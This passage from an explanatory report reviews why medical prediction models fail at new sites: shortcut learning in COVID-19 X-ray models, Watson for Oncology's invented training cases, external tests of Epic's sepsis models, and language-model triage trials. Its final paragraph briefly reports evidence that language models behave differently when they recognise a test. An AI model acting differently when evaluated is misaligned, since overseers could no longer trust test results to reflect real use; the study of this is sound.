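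*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) argues that conventional validity tests would have cleared the model, and that ethical review that starts only after training can miss such problems. The first claim is true of tests that compare the model's predictions with actual costs. But comparing how ill different groups are at the same score is also a fairly conventional test, and the model failed it badly. However, few people outside the company had the data to run that test.

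### COVID-19 scans from merged collections

Changing one column fixed most of the fault in the cost model, but the early COVID-19 imaging models had a more complicated problem because their developers often did not know whose scans they were using. In *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate*, Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2020) reviewed papers from January to October 2020 on models that used chest X-rays and CT scans to diagnose COVID-19 or predict its course. They examined in detail the 61 papers with adequate documentation and found no model fit for clinical use.

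Of the 61 papers, 32 used images from public datasets. Anyone could upload images to many of these datasets, and nobody guaranteed that a scan labelled COVID-19 came from a patient who had it. As a comparison group, 16 papers used pneumonia X-rays from children aged one to five, and commonly failed to mention their ages. A model trained on those children and on adults with COVID-19 can score well by distinguishing children from adults.

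The review also describes "Frankenstein datasets", which people assemble from existing datasets and redistribute under a new name. The makers of one such dataset did not realise that one of its components already contained another. Developers may therefore train on one dataset and test on another without knowing that the two share images. One paper claimed external validation on a dataset that included both of the paper's training datasets. Its method would have been sound if the datasets had been separate.

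This kind of overlap can occur even in well-documented data if developers ignore the records. Chen, Liu and Cheng (2026), in *Evolution of deep learning for structural magnetic resonance imaging analysis*, discuss a comparison of 15 model designs on 3,134 brain scans from 639 people in a well-documented Alzheimer's study. The researchers who ran the comparison divided the data by scan rather than by person, so someone's first scan could be in the training set and the next in the test set. They disclosed this, but their scores do not measure how well the models would do on new patients.

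### How the source of an image becomes a shortcut

Even when every label is correct and no image appears twice, a merged dataset can teach a model the wrong thing. It happens in this order:

1. A developer takes all the COVID-19 images from source A and all the other images from source B.
2. Each source leaves traces on its images, such as the style of the letter that marks the patient's left or right side, the position of the shoulders, or the sharpness of the picture.
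3. Training strengthens any pattern that reduces errors. In this dataset, every image from A has COVID-19 and no image from B does, so a model can get every answer right by recognising the source, without using the lungs at all.
4. The developer tests the model on images held back from the same two sources. The traces are there too, so the score is excellent.
5. A hospital starts to use the model on images from its own machines. Sick and healthy patients now have the same traces, and the model has lost its best clue.

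Researchers call this shortcut learning. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) considers it a major reason why no imaging models developed in the first year of the pandemic were clinically viable, and notes that adding more data does not necessarily help. More images from A and B would only make the traces easier to learn.

Roberts and colleagues describe a crude test by Maguolo and Nanni, who removed the lungs from X-rays. A model could still identify which collection an image came from, with an AUROC between 0.92 and nearly 1, and it classified images as COVID-19 or not with an AUROC of 0.68. With the lungs removed, the second figure should have been close to 0.5, the level expected by chance.

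In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) traced a shortcut from the training data to performance on new X-rays. They trained models the way several published teams had, with 408 COVID-positive X-rays from websites and figures in scientific papers, and about 112,000 negative ones from a single US hospital. The models did well on held-back images from these sources but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain.

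The drop in performance could also have come from a concept shift. Journals tend to print striking images, whereas the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, and some people who test positive have normal-looking lungs. The models might therefore have learned real signs of disease that some positive Spanish images lacked. To check, the researchers counted Spanish images as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, and performance still dropped.

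They also swapped the left-right markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. This raised the model's log odds of COVID-19 for the negative one by 13.85, multiplying the odds by about a million. Very few of 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size had as large an effect. The figure comes from one pair of images, so it shows that a marker can outweigh everything else in an X-ray but not how often this happens.

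#### Checks that a shortcut can pass

DeGrave and colleagues also trained models on the Spanish images alone, but using a single region did not solve the problem. These models too did well on held-back images and poorly on the other dataset. The negative images came from one hospital and the positive ones from several, in different years, and the models could apparently use those differences to tell the two groups apart.

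Testing a model at a new hospital, known as external validation, can miss shortcuts that also work there. Roberts and colleagues point out that very ill patients who cannot stand are often X-rayed from the front, while the standard view is from the back. A model that recognises the view can therefore seem to recognise severe disease at any hospital that follows this practice. DeGrave and colleagues found that models could identify the view and the patient's sex in images from hospitals outside their training data. They conclude that external validation alone may not expose a flawed model. A large drop in performance at a new site is good evidence of a problem, but a small drop is weaker evidence that there is none.

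Roberts and colleagues also recommend running the model on scans from before the pandemic. Every positive result must be false, so nobody needs to label the scans, much as the FTC did not need to identify Rite Aid's customers. This would catch a model that classifies any unfamiliar image as COVID-19. It could miss a model that relies on traces of where the positive training scans came from, because old hospital scans would not have those traces.

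Researchers can also look for shortcuts in a dataset before training a diagnostic model on it. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) describes "detectives", models built to respond to one irrelevant property, such as sharpness or contrast. If a sharpness detective can separate the COVID-19 images from the rest, sharpness is a potential shortcut. The detectives identified both sharpness and contrast as potential shortcuts in COVIDx, an early public dataset assembled by computer scientists, but neither in three datasets curated by medical professionals. The method tests only for properties that someone thought to build a detective for, so the markers and shoulders in the X-rays would have needed their own detectives.

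### Signatures of individual scanners

COVID-19 researchers merged collections that were visibly different. Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026), in *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, found that two machines of the same model can also differ enough to bias deep learning systems. Photoacoustic imaging sends laser pulses into the body and records the sound waves that come back, which can show how much oxygen the blood carries. The machines in the study differed in noise, laser energy and which sensors were faulty.

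The team corrected the scans to remove the visible differences, but a model could still distinguish two machines perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.0. It reached 0.98 when given only a patch three millimetres square, with all the wavelengths. Correcting images until a person sees no difference therefore does not guarantee that a model can't distinguish them.

The team then trained models to detect peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries that usually affects the legs, in scans of 295 people. They chose the training scans to vary how strongly the machine used was correlated with the disease. Models trained on scans with no correlation were about equally accurate on every test set. Models trained on scans with a correlation of 0.5 or −0.5 did well on test scans with the same correlation, but got worse as it weakened or reversed.

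Bias was already evident at a weak correlation of 0.25. If two machines scan equal numbers of people, and half of the people are ill overall, this means that 62.5% of the people scanned on one machine are ill, compared with 37.5% on the other. Two hospitals could easily differ by that much if one is a specialist centre.

The result may be weaker for other equipment. The two machines were different versions of the same product, and identical machines might be harder to tell apart. The disease was also much harder to detect than the machine, with an AUROC of about 0.77, so a model was more likely to use the machine's signature as a shortcut than if the disease had been obvious on a scan. Still, the study shows that developers need to count ill and healthy patients for each machine, not just for the whole dataset. They can do this only if someone recorded which machine made each scan.

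### Watson for Oncology

The imaging studies used data from patients, but IBM trained Watson for Oncology, which suggested cancer treatments, partly on invented cases. Doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer hospital in New York, helped train it. In 2018 the medical news site STAT obtained internal IBM slides that listed "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations", according to its report as reposted by the AI Incident Database. According to the slides, the training was largely to blame, because it had used a small number of invented cases and the expertise of a few specialists for each type of cancer.

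Both organisations objected. According to Advisory Board (2018), Memorial Sloan Kettering said that the errors came up while IBM was testing the system and did not reach patients. The cancer centre also said that it had trained Watson on real patients' data before IBM turned to invented cases. Fortune (2018) reported that IBM called the account inaccurate and out of date, and said that 230 hospitals used its oncology and genomics products.

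One reason to use invented cases is that old records contain treatments that doctors have since abandoned and few examples of rare combinations of illnesses. But an invented patient has no outcome, so the only available "right answer" is the treatment a specialist would choose. In the notation used for proxy labels, Y was the preference of a few doctors at one hospital and Y\* was the treatment that would help the patient most. A hospital that believed Watson had learned from the outcomes of thousands of patients would have been mistaken about the training data.

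#### What agreement with local doctors measures

Hospitals elsewhere compared Watson's recommendations with their own doctors' decisions. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies that found 33% agreement in Denmark and 12% for gastric cancer in China. However, the Daily Dot mentions a January 2018 study in which Watson's recommendations matched those of one hospital's panel of specialists in over 90% of breast cancer decisions.

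These figures measure agreement with doctors, not accuracy, because nobody had established which treatment was right. Suppose treatments A and B work equally well. Local doctors choose A for 80% of patients out of habit, and the software, trained on other doctors' habits, chooses A for 20%. If the choices are otherwise unrelated, they agree on only 32% of patients (16% where both choose A and 16% where both choose B), yet no patient is worse off. High agreement doesn't show that the software is right, either. Software that copies a hospital's outdated practice will agree with its doctors nearly every time, and software that agrees on 90% of patients may be dangerously wrong about the other 10%.

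Low agreement can also reflect which drugs a country pays for, or how a study scores cases with several acceptable treatments. But it does mean that a hospital's doctors would have to reject most of the software's advice or change how they treat people, which is a reason to suspect a transfer failure and examine the individual disagreements. Independent specialists could judge each pair of recommendations without knowing which came from the software, but their judgments would still be opinions. Finding out which treatment works better requires following patients' outcomes, preferably in a trial.

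### What outsiders need to trace the data

To find this kind of fault, researchers need the raw records, a note of each record's source, and a measure of the outcome that does not depend on the label they are checking. Obermeyer and colleagues had the software's inputs, its scores, the quantity it predicted and the patients' later health. They call this a rare opportunity because companies usually keep widely used algorithms private, so outsiders have to guess why the results differ between groups. Privacy rules prevented them from publishing the patients' data, so they released their code with an artificial dataset that other researchers can use to check the method but not the finding.

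Academic models are not always easier to examine. Only 13 of the 61 COVID-19 papers in the review by Roberts and colleagues came with code, and only seven of those also came with the trained model's parameters. DeGrave and colleagues trained their own versions of published designs. Their results are good evidence about that way of building models, but they do not show how much any particular published model relied on shortcuts.

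Information about where each record came from is often lost when people share data. Hospital scanners save images in a format that can also store the scanner's manufacturer and settings. Many public COVID-19 datasets contain JPEG or PNG copies without this information, so nobody can use them to count how many ill patients were scanned on each machine. Of the 37 deep-learning papers in the review, 26 did not report the age, sex or other characteristics of the people in their training and test sets. Standards for documenting datasets call for such details, but a developer who downloads a copy of a copy may be unable to find them.

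An independent measure of the outcome is often the hardest thing to get. Obermeyer and colleagues could use blood tests because the hospital had already done them for other reasons. For a condition such as sepsis, the outcome can depend on which definition the researchers choose. Researchers also can't go back and check whether the anonymous patients in a public X-ray collection had COVID-19.

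## Tests of hospital prediction models at new sites

A hospital that buys a prediction model usually can't inspect the data behind it, but it can test the finished model on its own patients. Researchers have done this repeatedly with a sepsis warning model from the US company Epic Systems. Epic's electronic medical records software serves 54% of US patients by the company's chief executive's count, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors’* (2024).

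### Version 1 at the University of Michigan

Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018. Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that the company used data from 405,000 patient encounters, meaning hospital stays and emergency visits. The data came from three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, and hundreds of hospitals adopted the model. It gives each patient a new score from 0 to 100 every 15 or 20 minutes, and each hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert.

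*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, a 2021 study of 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, found an AUROC of only 0.63. With alerts at a score of 6 or more, the model flagged 6,971 patients (18%), of whom 843, or about one in eight, had sepsis. It missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis (67%). All but 183 of the 843 got antibiotics in good time anyway, so staff would have had to check about 38 flagged patients to find each one whose treatment was late.

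Epic disputed the study. According to Jercich, the company said that the researchers had not tuned the model for the hospital, and that their low threshold suited a rapid response team better than ordinary doctors and nurses. It also pointed out that the 183 patients might otherwise have been missed, which is a fair point if a hospital can carry out 38 checks for each of them. The objection about the threshold is weaker, because 6 was within the range Epic recommended and a higher threshold would have missed more than 67% of cases. The threshold also has no effect on AUROC, so it can't explain the 0.63.

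Epic later made the opposite complaint about another study. *Epic's sepsis model less timely, study finds*, in Becker's Hospital Review, quotes the company as saying that the alerts were late because the threshold was several points higher than most customers used. Both complaints may be right, since a low threshold causes false alarms and a high one delays or prevents alerts.

### A label that depended on doctors' suspicions

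The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* gives an explanation from Karandeep Singh, a researcher on the 2021 study. Epic had identified sepsis in its training data from billing codes, which departments and hospitals use differently. It had also dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. The label was therefore a proxy that recorded sepsis doctors had noticed and billed for. Singh thought the researchers and Epic disagreed about what counts as sepsis and when it begins, and he did not think Epic's analysis was wrong.

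Version 1 also used antibiotics as an input, so a patient's score could rise because a doctor already suspected sepsis and had started treatment. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, call this label leakage, which means that the inputs contain information about the answer that would not be available when a prediction is useful. To measure its effect, they took 77,582 stays at Michigan and changed only which scores they counted:

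| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Scores from before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

An order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test counted as a sign of treatment. Lactate is a substance that builds up in the blood in severe sepsis. In 85% of the stays with sepsis, at least one such order came before the patient met the sepsis criteria. An early warning is most useful before the first of these orders, but the model did no better than guessing during that period.

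The 0.87 in the table's first row is higher than any figure Epic had reported, even though the patients' hospital had supplied none of the training data. Testing at a new site would therefore not have exposed the fault on its own. If Michigan's researchers had counted every score until discharge, they might have concluded that the model worked better at their hospital than Epic had promised. They found the weakness by checking when sepsis began and which scores came early enough to help.

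Label leakage explains only part of the drop. Any model will struggle early in a stay, when less is known about the patient. Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without any of the doctors' orders. Its AUROC also fell when they restricted it to the time before treatment, from 0.60 to 0.51, a drop of 0.09 compared with 0.15 for Epic's model. On this rough comparison, more than half of Epic's drop came from having to predict earlier with less data.

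### Nine hospitals in one network

Version 1's performance varied between hospitals, so the poor result at Michigan does not mean that it was equally poor everywhere. Lyons and colleagues tested it on more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals in one network between 2020 and 2022. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* summarises their finding that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more people with several illnesses. This may be because sepsis is harder to distinguish from the other problems of very sick patients.

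Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, obtained results for each of the nine hospitals from Lyons's team. AUROC tended to be lower where sepsis was more common. It was 0.54 and 0.56 in the two hospitals where about 12% of patients had sepsis, and 0.72 in the two where 4.0% and 4.8% did. The same team tested all nine hospitals, so differences in research methods probably don't explain the variation. But AUROC did not fall consistently as the sepsis rate rose. It was 0.60 in a hospital with a rate of 6.5% and 0.70 in one with a rate of 8.2%, so another hospital could not have predicted its own AUROC from its sepsis rate.

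A model's behaviour can also change over time at the same hospital. The University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* reports that alerts from version 1 jumped when the pandemic began, even though the hospitals had cancelled planned operations and so had fewer patients.

### Version 2 at four health systems

Epic released a new model in 2022 that uses a different type of algorithm. Hospitals can retrain it on their own past patients, and Epic recommends using at least 35,000 encounters. Epic also changed the label from billing codes to Sepsis-3, an international definition that requires a suspected infection and signs of organ damage. Epic told Becker's Hospital Review in *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* that doctors from leading healthcare organisations had helped it choose this definition. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals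 were using version 2, but more than 100 organisations still used version 1.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested version 2 on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems, each of which had retrained it. To compare them, the researchers found the score at each site that caught 60% of sepsis cases:

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
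|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that caught 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity at that score | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| PPV at that score | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

Version 2 did better than version 1 at every site and every threshold. Version 1 ran in the background on the same patients, and its AUROC was between 0.65 and 0.84 and its PPV between 7% and 14%. Version 2 also depended less on doctors noticing sepsis first. When the researchers counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, its AUROC was still between 0.80 and 0.90.

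The differences between sites are harder to interpret. MetroHealth had the highest AUROC, 0.92, but half of its encounters lasted about five hours or less, so many of its patients probably had minor problems. A model can easily rank a patient with a sprained ankle below one with sepsis. Michigan and Oregon, which are referral centres for complicated cases, had longer stays and lower AUROCs. MetroHealth's higher AUROC therefore doesn't show that the model is better there than at other sites at identifying sepsis among seriously ill patients.

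The figures also leave out some patients with sepsis. Epic advises hospitals not to rely on scores from the first hour unless a blood count is available, so the researchers excluded anyone who met the criteria for sepsis in that hour without one. This removed between 10% and 30% of sepsis cases, with the highest share at Michigan. Counting those patients as missed would lower the model's sensitivity at Michigan from 60% to about 42%.

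### What happens when a hospital copies another's threshold

A hospital new to the model might want to copy the alert threshold of one that has used it for a year. At its own threshold of 14, Michigan flags about 810 of its 1,345 patients with sepsis and about 5,300 patients without it. If Michigan adopted Emory's threshold of 37, it would no longer flag patients whose scores peaked between 14 and 36. If half of the 810 are in that range, sensitivity would fall from 60% to 30%, and about 400 more patients with sepsis would trigger no alert.

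This mistake could easily look like an improvement. Staff would get fewer alerts, and a larger share of them would probably be correct, because patients with higher scores are more likely to have sepsis. A committee that reviewed only the alerts would not notice the problem, because the additional patients the model missed would not have triggered alerts.

Suppose Emory adopted Michigan's threshold of 14. With its own threshold of 37, Emory flags about 1,100 of its 1,880 patients with sepsis and about 3,200 of the 52,540 without it. A threshold of 14 would catch more sepsis but cause more false alarms. If specificity fell to Michigan's 83%, Emory would have about 8,900 false alarms, and the PPV could not exceed 17% even if Emory caught every case. Staff would soon notice the mistake, because they could be getting more than twice as many alerts.

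Part of the problem is that each site had retrained the model, so the four health systems were in effect using four different models. A score of 14 could mean different things at different sites. The scores are not probabilities, so a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk of sepsis. A threshold of 25, which Epic suggests as a starting point for evaluating version 2, would have caught less than 60% of cases at Michigan and more than 60% at the other three systems.

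Thresholds can also fail to transfer when the model has not been retrained, because the patients are different. Patel and colleagues compare two studies that used a threshold of 45 for Epic's End-of-Life Care Index, which estimates a patient's risk of death. Sensitivity was 63% in people with metastatic cancer at Stanford but 23% in adults aged 65 or over in the south-eastern US. Specificity was 70% in the Stanford group and 98% in the south-eastern group.

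A hospital can run a silent trial on its own patients and choose the threshold that gives the sensitivity it wants, rather than copying one from elsewhere. But to measure sensitivity, it first has to decide which patients had sepsis.

### One group of patients and three definitions of sepsis

Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals in the north-eastern US, ran a silent trial of version 2 from March to August 2024. It had retrained the model on about 250,000 of its own encounters, with Sepsis-3 as the label. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, then scored it on 198,494 new encounters against three definitions that are all in common use:

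| Definition | Main use | Patients with sepsis | AUROC | PPV at a balanced threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research and building models | 2.9% | 0.89 | 11.4% |
| SEP-1 | Judging the quality of hospital care | 1.2% | 0.94 | 6.8% |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health statistics | 2.0% | 0.85 | 5.9% |

Every row uses the same patients and scores. Changing the definition of sepsis moved the AUROC by 0.09, almost as much as the 0.10 gap between the best and worst of the four health systems in the study by Wong and colleagues. Two hospitals that report different AUROCs may therefore have models that work equally well. Which definition gives the best result also depends on the measure, since SEP-1 gives the highest AUROC and Sepsis-3 the highest PPV.

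A single AUROC for the whole group also can't show large differences between types of patient. About two thirds of the encounters were emergency visits that ended without admission, and only 0.3% of those patients had sepsis by the Sepsis-3 definition. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUROC was 0.75, compared with 0.89 for the whole group. A hospital that wants the alert for its wards would learn little from the overall figure.

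Dutta and colleagues also checked whether the model's scores relied on doctors' existing suspicions. For Sepsis-3, AUROC did not fall when they counted only scores from before orders for blood cultures or antibiotics, but it fell to 0.75 when they counted only those from before the first lactate order. Wong and colleagues had found almost no drop in a similar check on lactate orders. Version 2 seems to depend much less on doctors' actions than version 1, but it may still depend on them at some hospitals.

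The Sepsis-3 label still depends on what doctors do. Wong and colleagues counted an infection as suspected only if someone had ordered a culture and given antibiotics. A patient with sepsis whom nobody treated therefore counts as not having it, in both the training data and the test, and an alert for that patient would count as false. As with the cost label, a second hospital that uses the same definition will repeat the error.

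Live alerts can also affect which patients are recorded as having sepsis, because a doctor who sees one may order a culture and antibiotics, and those orders count towards the diagnosis on record. Wong and colleagues checked for this effect and found that sepsis rates had not changed after version 2 was introduced. But all four sites had already been using version 1 for alerts, so this suggests only that switching versions made little difference. The silent trial in Massachusetts avoided the problem because no clinician saw the scores.

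### Counting patients or counting alerts

A patient who gets a score every 15 minutes has almost 200 scores after two days, and any of them could set off an alert. Most studies keep only one score per patient, usually the highest. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) evaluated version 2 of the sepsis model both per patient and per score, on 31,951 stays at three Boston-area hospitals.

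With one score per patient, the sepsis model's AUROC was 0.86 and its PPV was 14.5%. When the test was repeated for each hour of a stay, using the highest score from the previous two hours to predict whether sepsis would begin in the next eight, the AUROC was 0.62 and the PPV was 4%, or 24 false alerts for every correct one. In a simulation of the common practice of silencing further alerts about a patient for eight hours after an alert, the AUROC fell to 0.53, apparently because early false alarms blocked later correct alerts.

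Tuttle and colleagues argue that the first method overstates the model's performance. For patients who developed sepsis, it uses only scores from the eight hours before onset, so it ignores any earlier false alarms. Patients without sepsis had a median stay of under five hours, which left little time for false alarms. The second method is stricter, but the right choice depends on how the alerts are used. A nurse who has to respond to each alert needs to know how often an alert is right, whereas a hospital that keeps a daily list of patients to watch may care more about whether the model flags each sepsis case at some point. Wong and colleagues also found that only 2% to 4% of individual scores above the threshold were followed by sepsis within four hours.

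The Boston-area hospitals had not retrained the model, but its AUROC there was 0.86, within the range at the four health systems that had. Version 2 may therefore be better mainly because of its new label and algorithm, and retraining may add less than Epic and many researchers expect. A proper test would run version 2 with and without retraining on the same patients, which neither study did.

### How typical Epic's sepsis model is

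Patel and colleagues reviewed 22 independent studies of Epic's prediction tools, covering more than 2.3 million patients. They had enough results to combine for five tools, including version 1 of the sepsis model:

| What the tool predicts | AUROC reported by Epic | Average AUROC in independent tests |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden deterioration | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Sepsis (version 1) | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 |
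| Risk of death | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 |

The sepsis model was among those that lost the most accuracy at new sites. The deterioration tool kept its accuracy on average, and the readmission tool lost little. A review of intensive-care models from many developers found a mean AUROC loss of 0.037 at new sites, so a drop as large as that of version 1 of the sepsis model is unusual.

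Epic told Vaidya, a healthcare journalist, that most of the studies in the meta-analysis covered its first-generation models. It said that hospitals can adapt its current sepsis model, version 2, to their own patients, and that the advice to test and customise locally matched its own guidance. This is a reasonable defence of version 2, but it doesn't apply to the many organisations that were still using version 1 in 2025.

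An average also says little about the next hospital. The average of 0.65 for version 1 comes with a 95% confidence interval of 0.61 to 0.70, and a buyer might take this as the range to expect. But the interval describes the uncertainty in the average across sites. The range for one new site is much wider, and a rough formula for it is:

mean ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n)

Here n is the number of results, s is their standard deviation, and t is a multiplier of about 2.2 for a sample this small. The 11 results for version 1 have a mean of 0.65 and a standard deviation of 0.063, so the range for a twelfth hospital runs from about 0.50, where the model would be no better than chance, to about 0.79, where it would perform as Epic had reported.

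Even this range overstates how much a buyer can learn from the 11 results. Nine came from a single network, and the other two are from the University of Michigan in overlapping periods, so they probably include some of the same patients. Hospitals elsewhere may differ from these in ways that the spread does not reflect.

Duke University's Sepsis Watch shows that a model can stay accurate at new sites. Its developers trained it on patients at one large academic centre in 2014 and 2015. In a later test with about 205,000 encounters, it remained accurate in four emergency departments run by Summa Health, a non-profit health system in Ohio. Two of the departments were not attached to a hospital. However, all four belonged to one organisation, and the test covered only the first 36 hours of each encounter. Epic's version 2 also did best in emergency departments, so Sepsis Watch may have succeeded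 partly because emergency patients are easier to rank by risk.

### Whether patients benefit

None of these accuracy tests measured whether alerts help patients. An accurate model can be useless if doctors ignore its alerts or have already started treatment, and a less accurate one may still help if it prompts someone to look at a patient sooner.

Some evidence suggests that version 1 helped at one hospital. MetroHealth, the Cleveland health system that later took part in the four-site study, randomly assigned emergency patients to usual care or to a group whose clinicians could see the alerts. Patients in the alert group got antibiotics sooner and had more days alive and out of hospital. Epic's director of nursing told Healthcare IT News that patients with sepsis received antibiotics almost an hour faster (*Epic's director of nursing discusses new research on its sepsis early warning*).

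Kamran and colleagues cite a study in which version 1 did not get antibiotics to patients sooner. Dutta and colleagues discuss a study in which patients' odds of dying from sepsis in hospital were 44% lower after a hospital introduced the alert than before. They consider this comparison highly prone to bias, partly because staff who are looking harder for sepsis will find milder cases. The death rate among recorded cases can then fall even if nobody gets better treatment.

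MetroHealth's randomised trial is better evidence because it compared similar patients over the same period, but its result may not hold at other hospitals. Version 1 had an AUROC of 0.77 in a later test in a MetroHealth emergency department, compared with 0.63 for inpatients at Michigan. MetroHealth also sent the alerts to both pharmacists and doctors, so a hospital that installed the software without involving pharmacists might not give antibiotics any faster.

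## Trials that compare language models' test scores with results in use

The sepsis alert in MetroHealth's trial did one job, whereas large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from huge collections of text and can attempt almost any task described in words. The same model may advise a patient about a headache and a doctor about a prescription. Developers mostly keep the training data secret, so a hospital cannot check what a label meant or which patients the data covered, as researchers did for the cost model and Epic's sepsis model. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* that this secrecy limits what anyone can infer about a model's performance in new settings, even when it does well on test questions from poorer countries.

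The claim that a language model is fit for a use rests almost entirely on tests, so the test data have to match that use, and often they don't. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* (Bielick, Awwad and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 5% of 519 studies of language models in healthcare used data from real patients. Accuracy on medical exam questions is a more common measure, and GPT-4 already scored 80% to 90% on the US licensing exam without special training.

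### Chatbots with and without human users

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models' medical knowledge helps members of the public who use them. They gave 1,298 UK adults descriptions, drawn from a set of ten, of health problems that might arise at home. Participants chose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had in mind. Three doctors had agreed on the right action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website.

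When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and the right action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often as the people using the models, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

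The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, partly because users left out details. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. Users also did little better than if they had picked from the models' suggestions at random. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct, and 38.7% of the conditions in users' final answers were correct.

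The wording of users' messages also affected the advice they received. Two users sent very similar descriptions of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain. One was advised to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

The participants were not ill, and people in real pain might describe their symptoms better or worse than people summarising a page of text. The study also ran from August to October 2024, and much stronger models have been released since. Some may be better at asking for missing details, but Bean and colleagues consider it unclear whether higher test scores will lead to better results with users.

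### Why exam questions and simulated patients were poor guides

Construct validity is the extent to which a test measures what its name suggests. A high score on a medical exam is evidence of medical knowledge, but the writer of each question has already gathered the facts and chosen which to include. A chatbot that advises the public also has to get the facts from someone who may not know which ones matter, and then explain the answer well enough for that person to use it.

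Bean and colleagues also tested the models on 236 licensing-exam questions about the conditions in their scenarios and compared the scores with those of the models' users. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on the questions about a condition, but fewer than 20% of its users gave the right answer. The two sets of scores were largely uncorrelated, so a developer could not have used the exam to find the conditions that needed more work.

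Simulated patients predicted real users' results poorly, although they seem closer to real use. The researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing the patient, instructed to use simple language and show no medical knowledge. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, much more often than real people. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right action or all ten chose a wrong one. Their scores were only weakly related to real users' scores for choosing an action, and unrelated for naming conditions. One model playing ten patients probably leaves out much the same details each time, without the variation found among ten people.

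Some tests may not measure knowledge. Bielick and colleagues describe an experiment in which leading medical models could still answer questions correctly after testers removed critical information from them. A model that does this must be relying on something other than the reasoning the question is meant to test.

### How the format of a test changes its result

A poorly matched test can also make a model look worse than it is. An earlier study reported that ChatGPT Health, a consumer chatbot, recommended less urgent care than the patient needed in 51.6% of emergencies. That test required the chatbot to choose one of four letters and did not let it ask questions. The figure came from 64 answers to 16 variants of four cases.

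In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested six newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on the original versions of those cases. With the original format, the models under-triaged 17% of the time. When the researchers rewrote the cases as patients' messages, the figure was 50% if the models could answer freely and 21% if they had to choose a lettered option. In every free-text "failure", the model had recommended same-day care, which the scoring counted as "within 24 to 48 hours" instead of "emergency department now".

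Format had the opposite effect in the team's separate experiment with an asthma case. Gemini 3.1 Pro never chose the lettered option for emergency care in 25 attempts, but recommended emergency care in all 25 free-text answers. Two Claude models got the case right every time in both formats. So no standard correction would turn an exam score into an estimate of safety in use. Fraile Navarro and colleagues caution that each format produces a new answer, so they cannot fully separate changes in the advice from changes in how the scoring treats it.

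Test behaviour may also fail to carry over to use because of evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Fraile Navarro and colleagues cite evidence that language models behave differently when they recognise a test. Lettered options and laboratory values with reference ranges are typical of exams but rare in messages from worried people. If a model is more careful when its input contains such cues, its score is accurate for exam-like inputs but misleading for all others.

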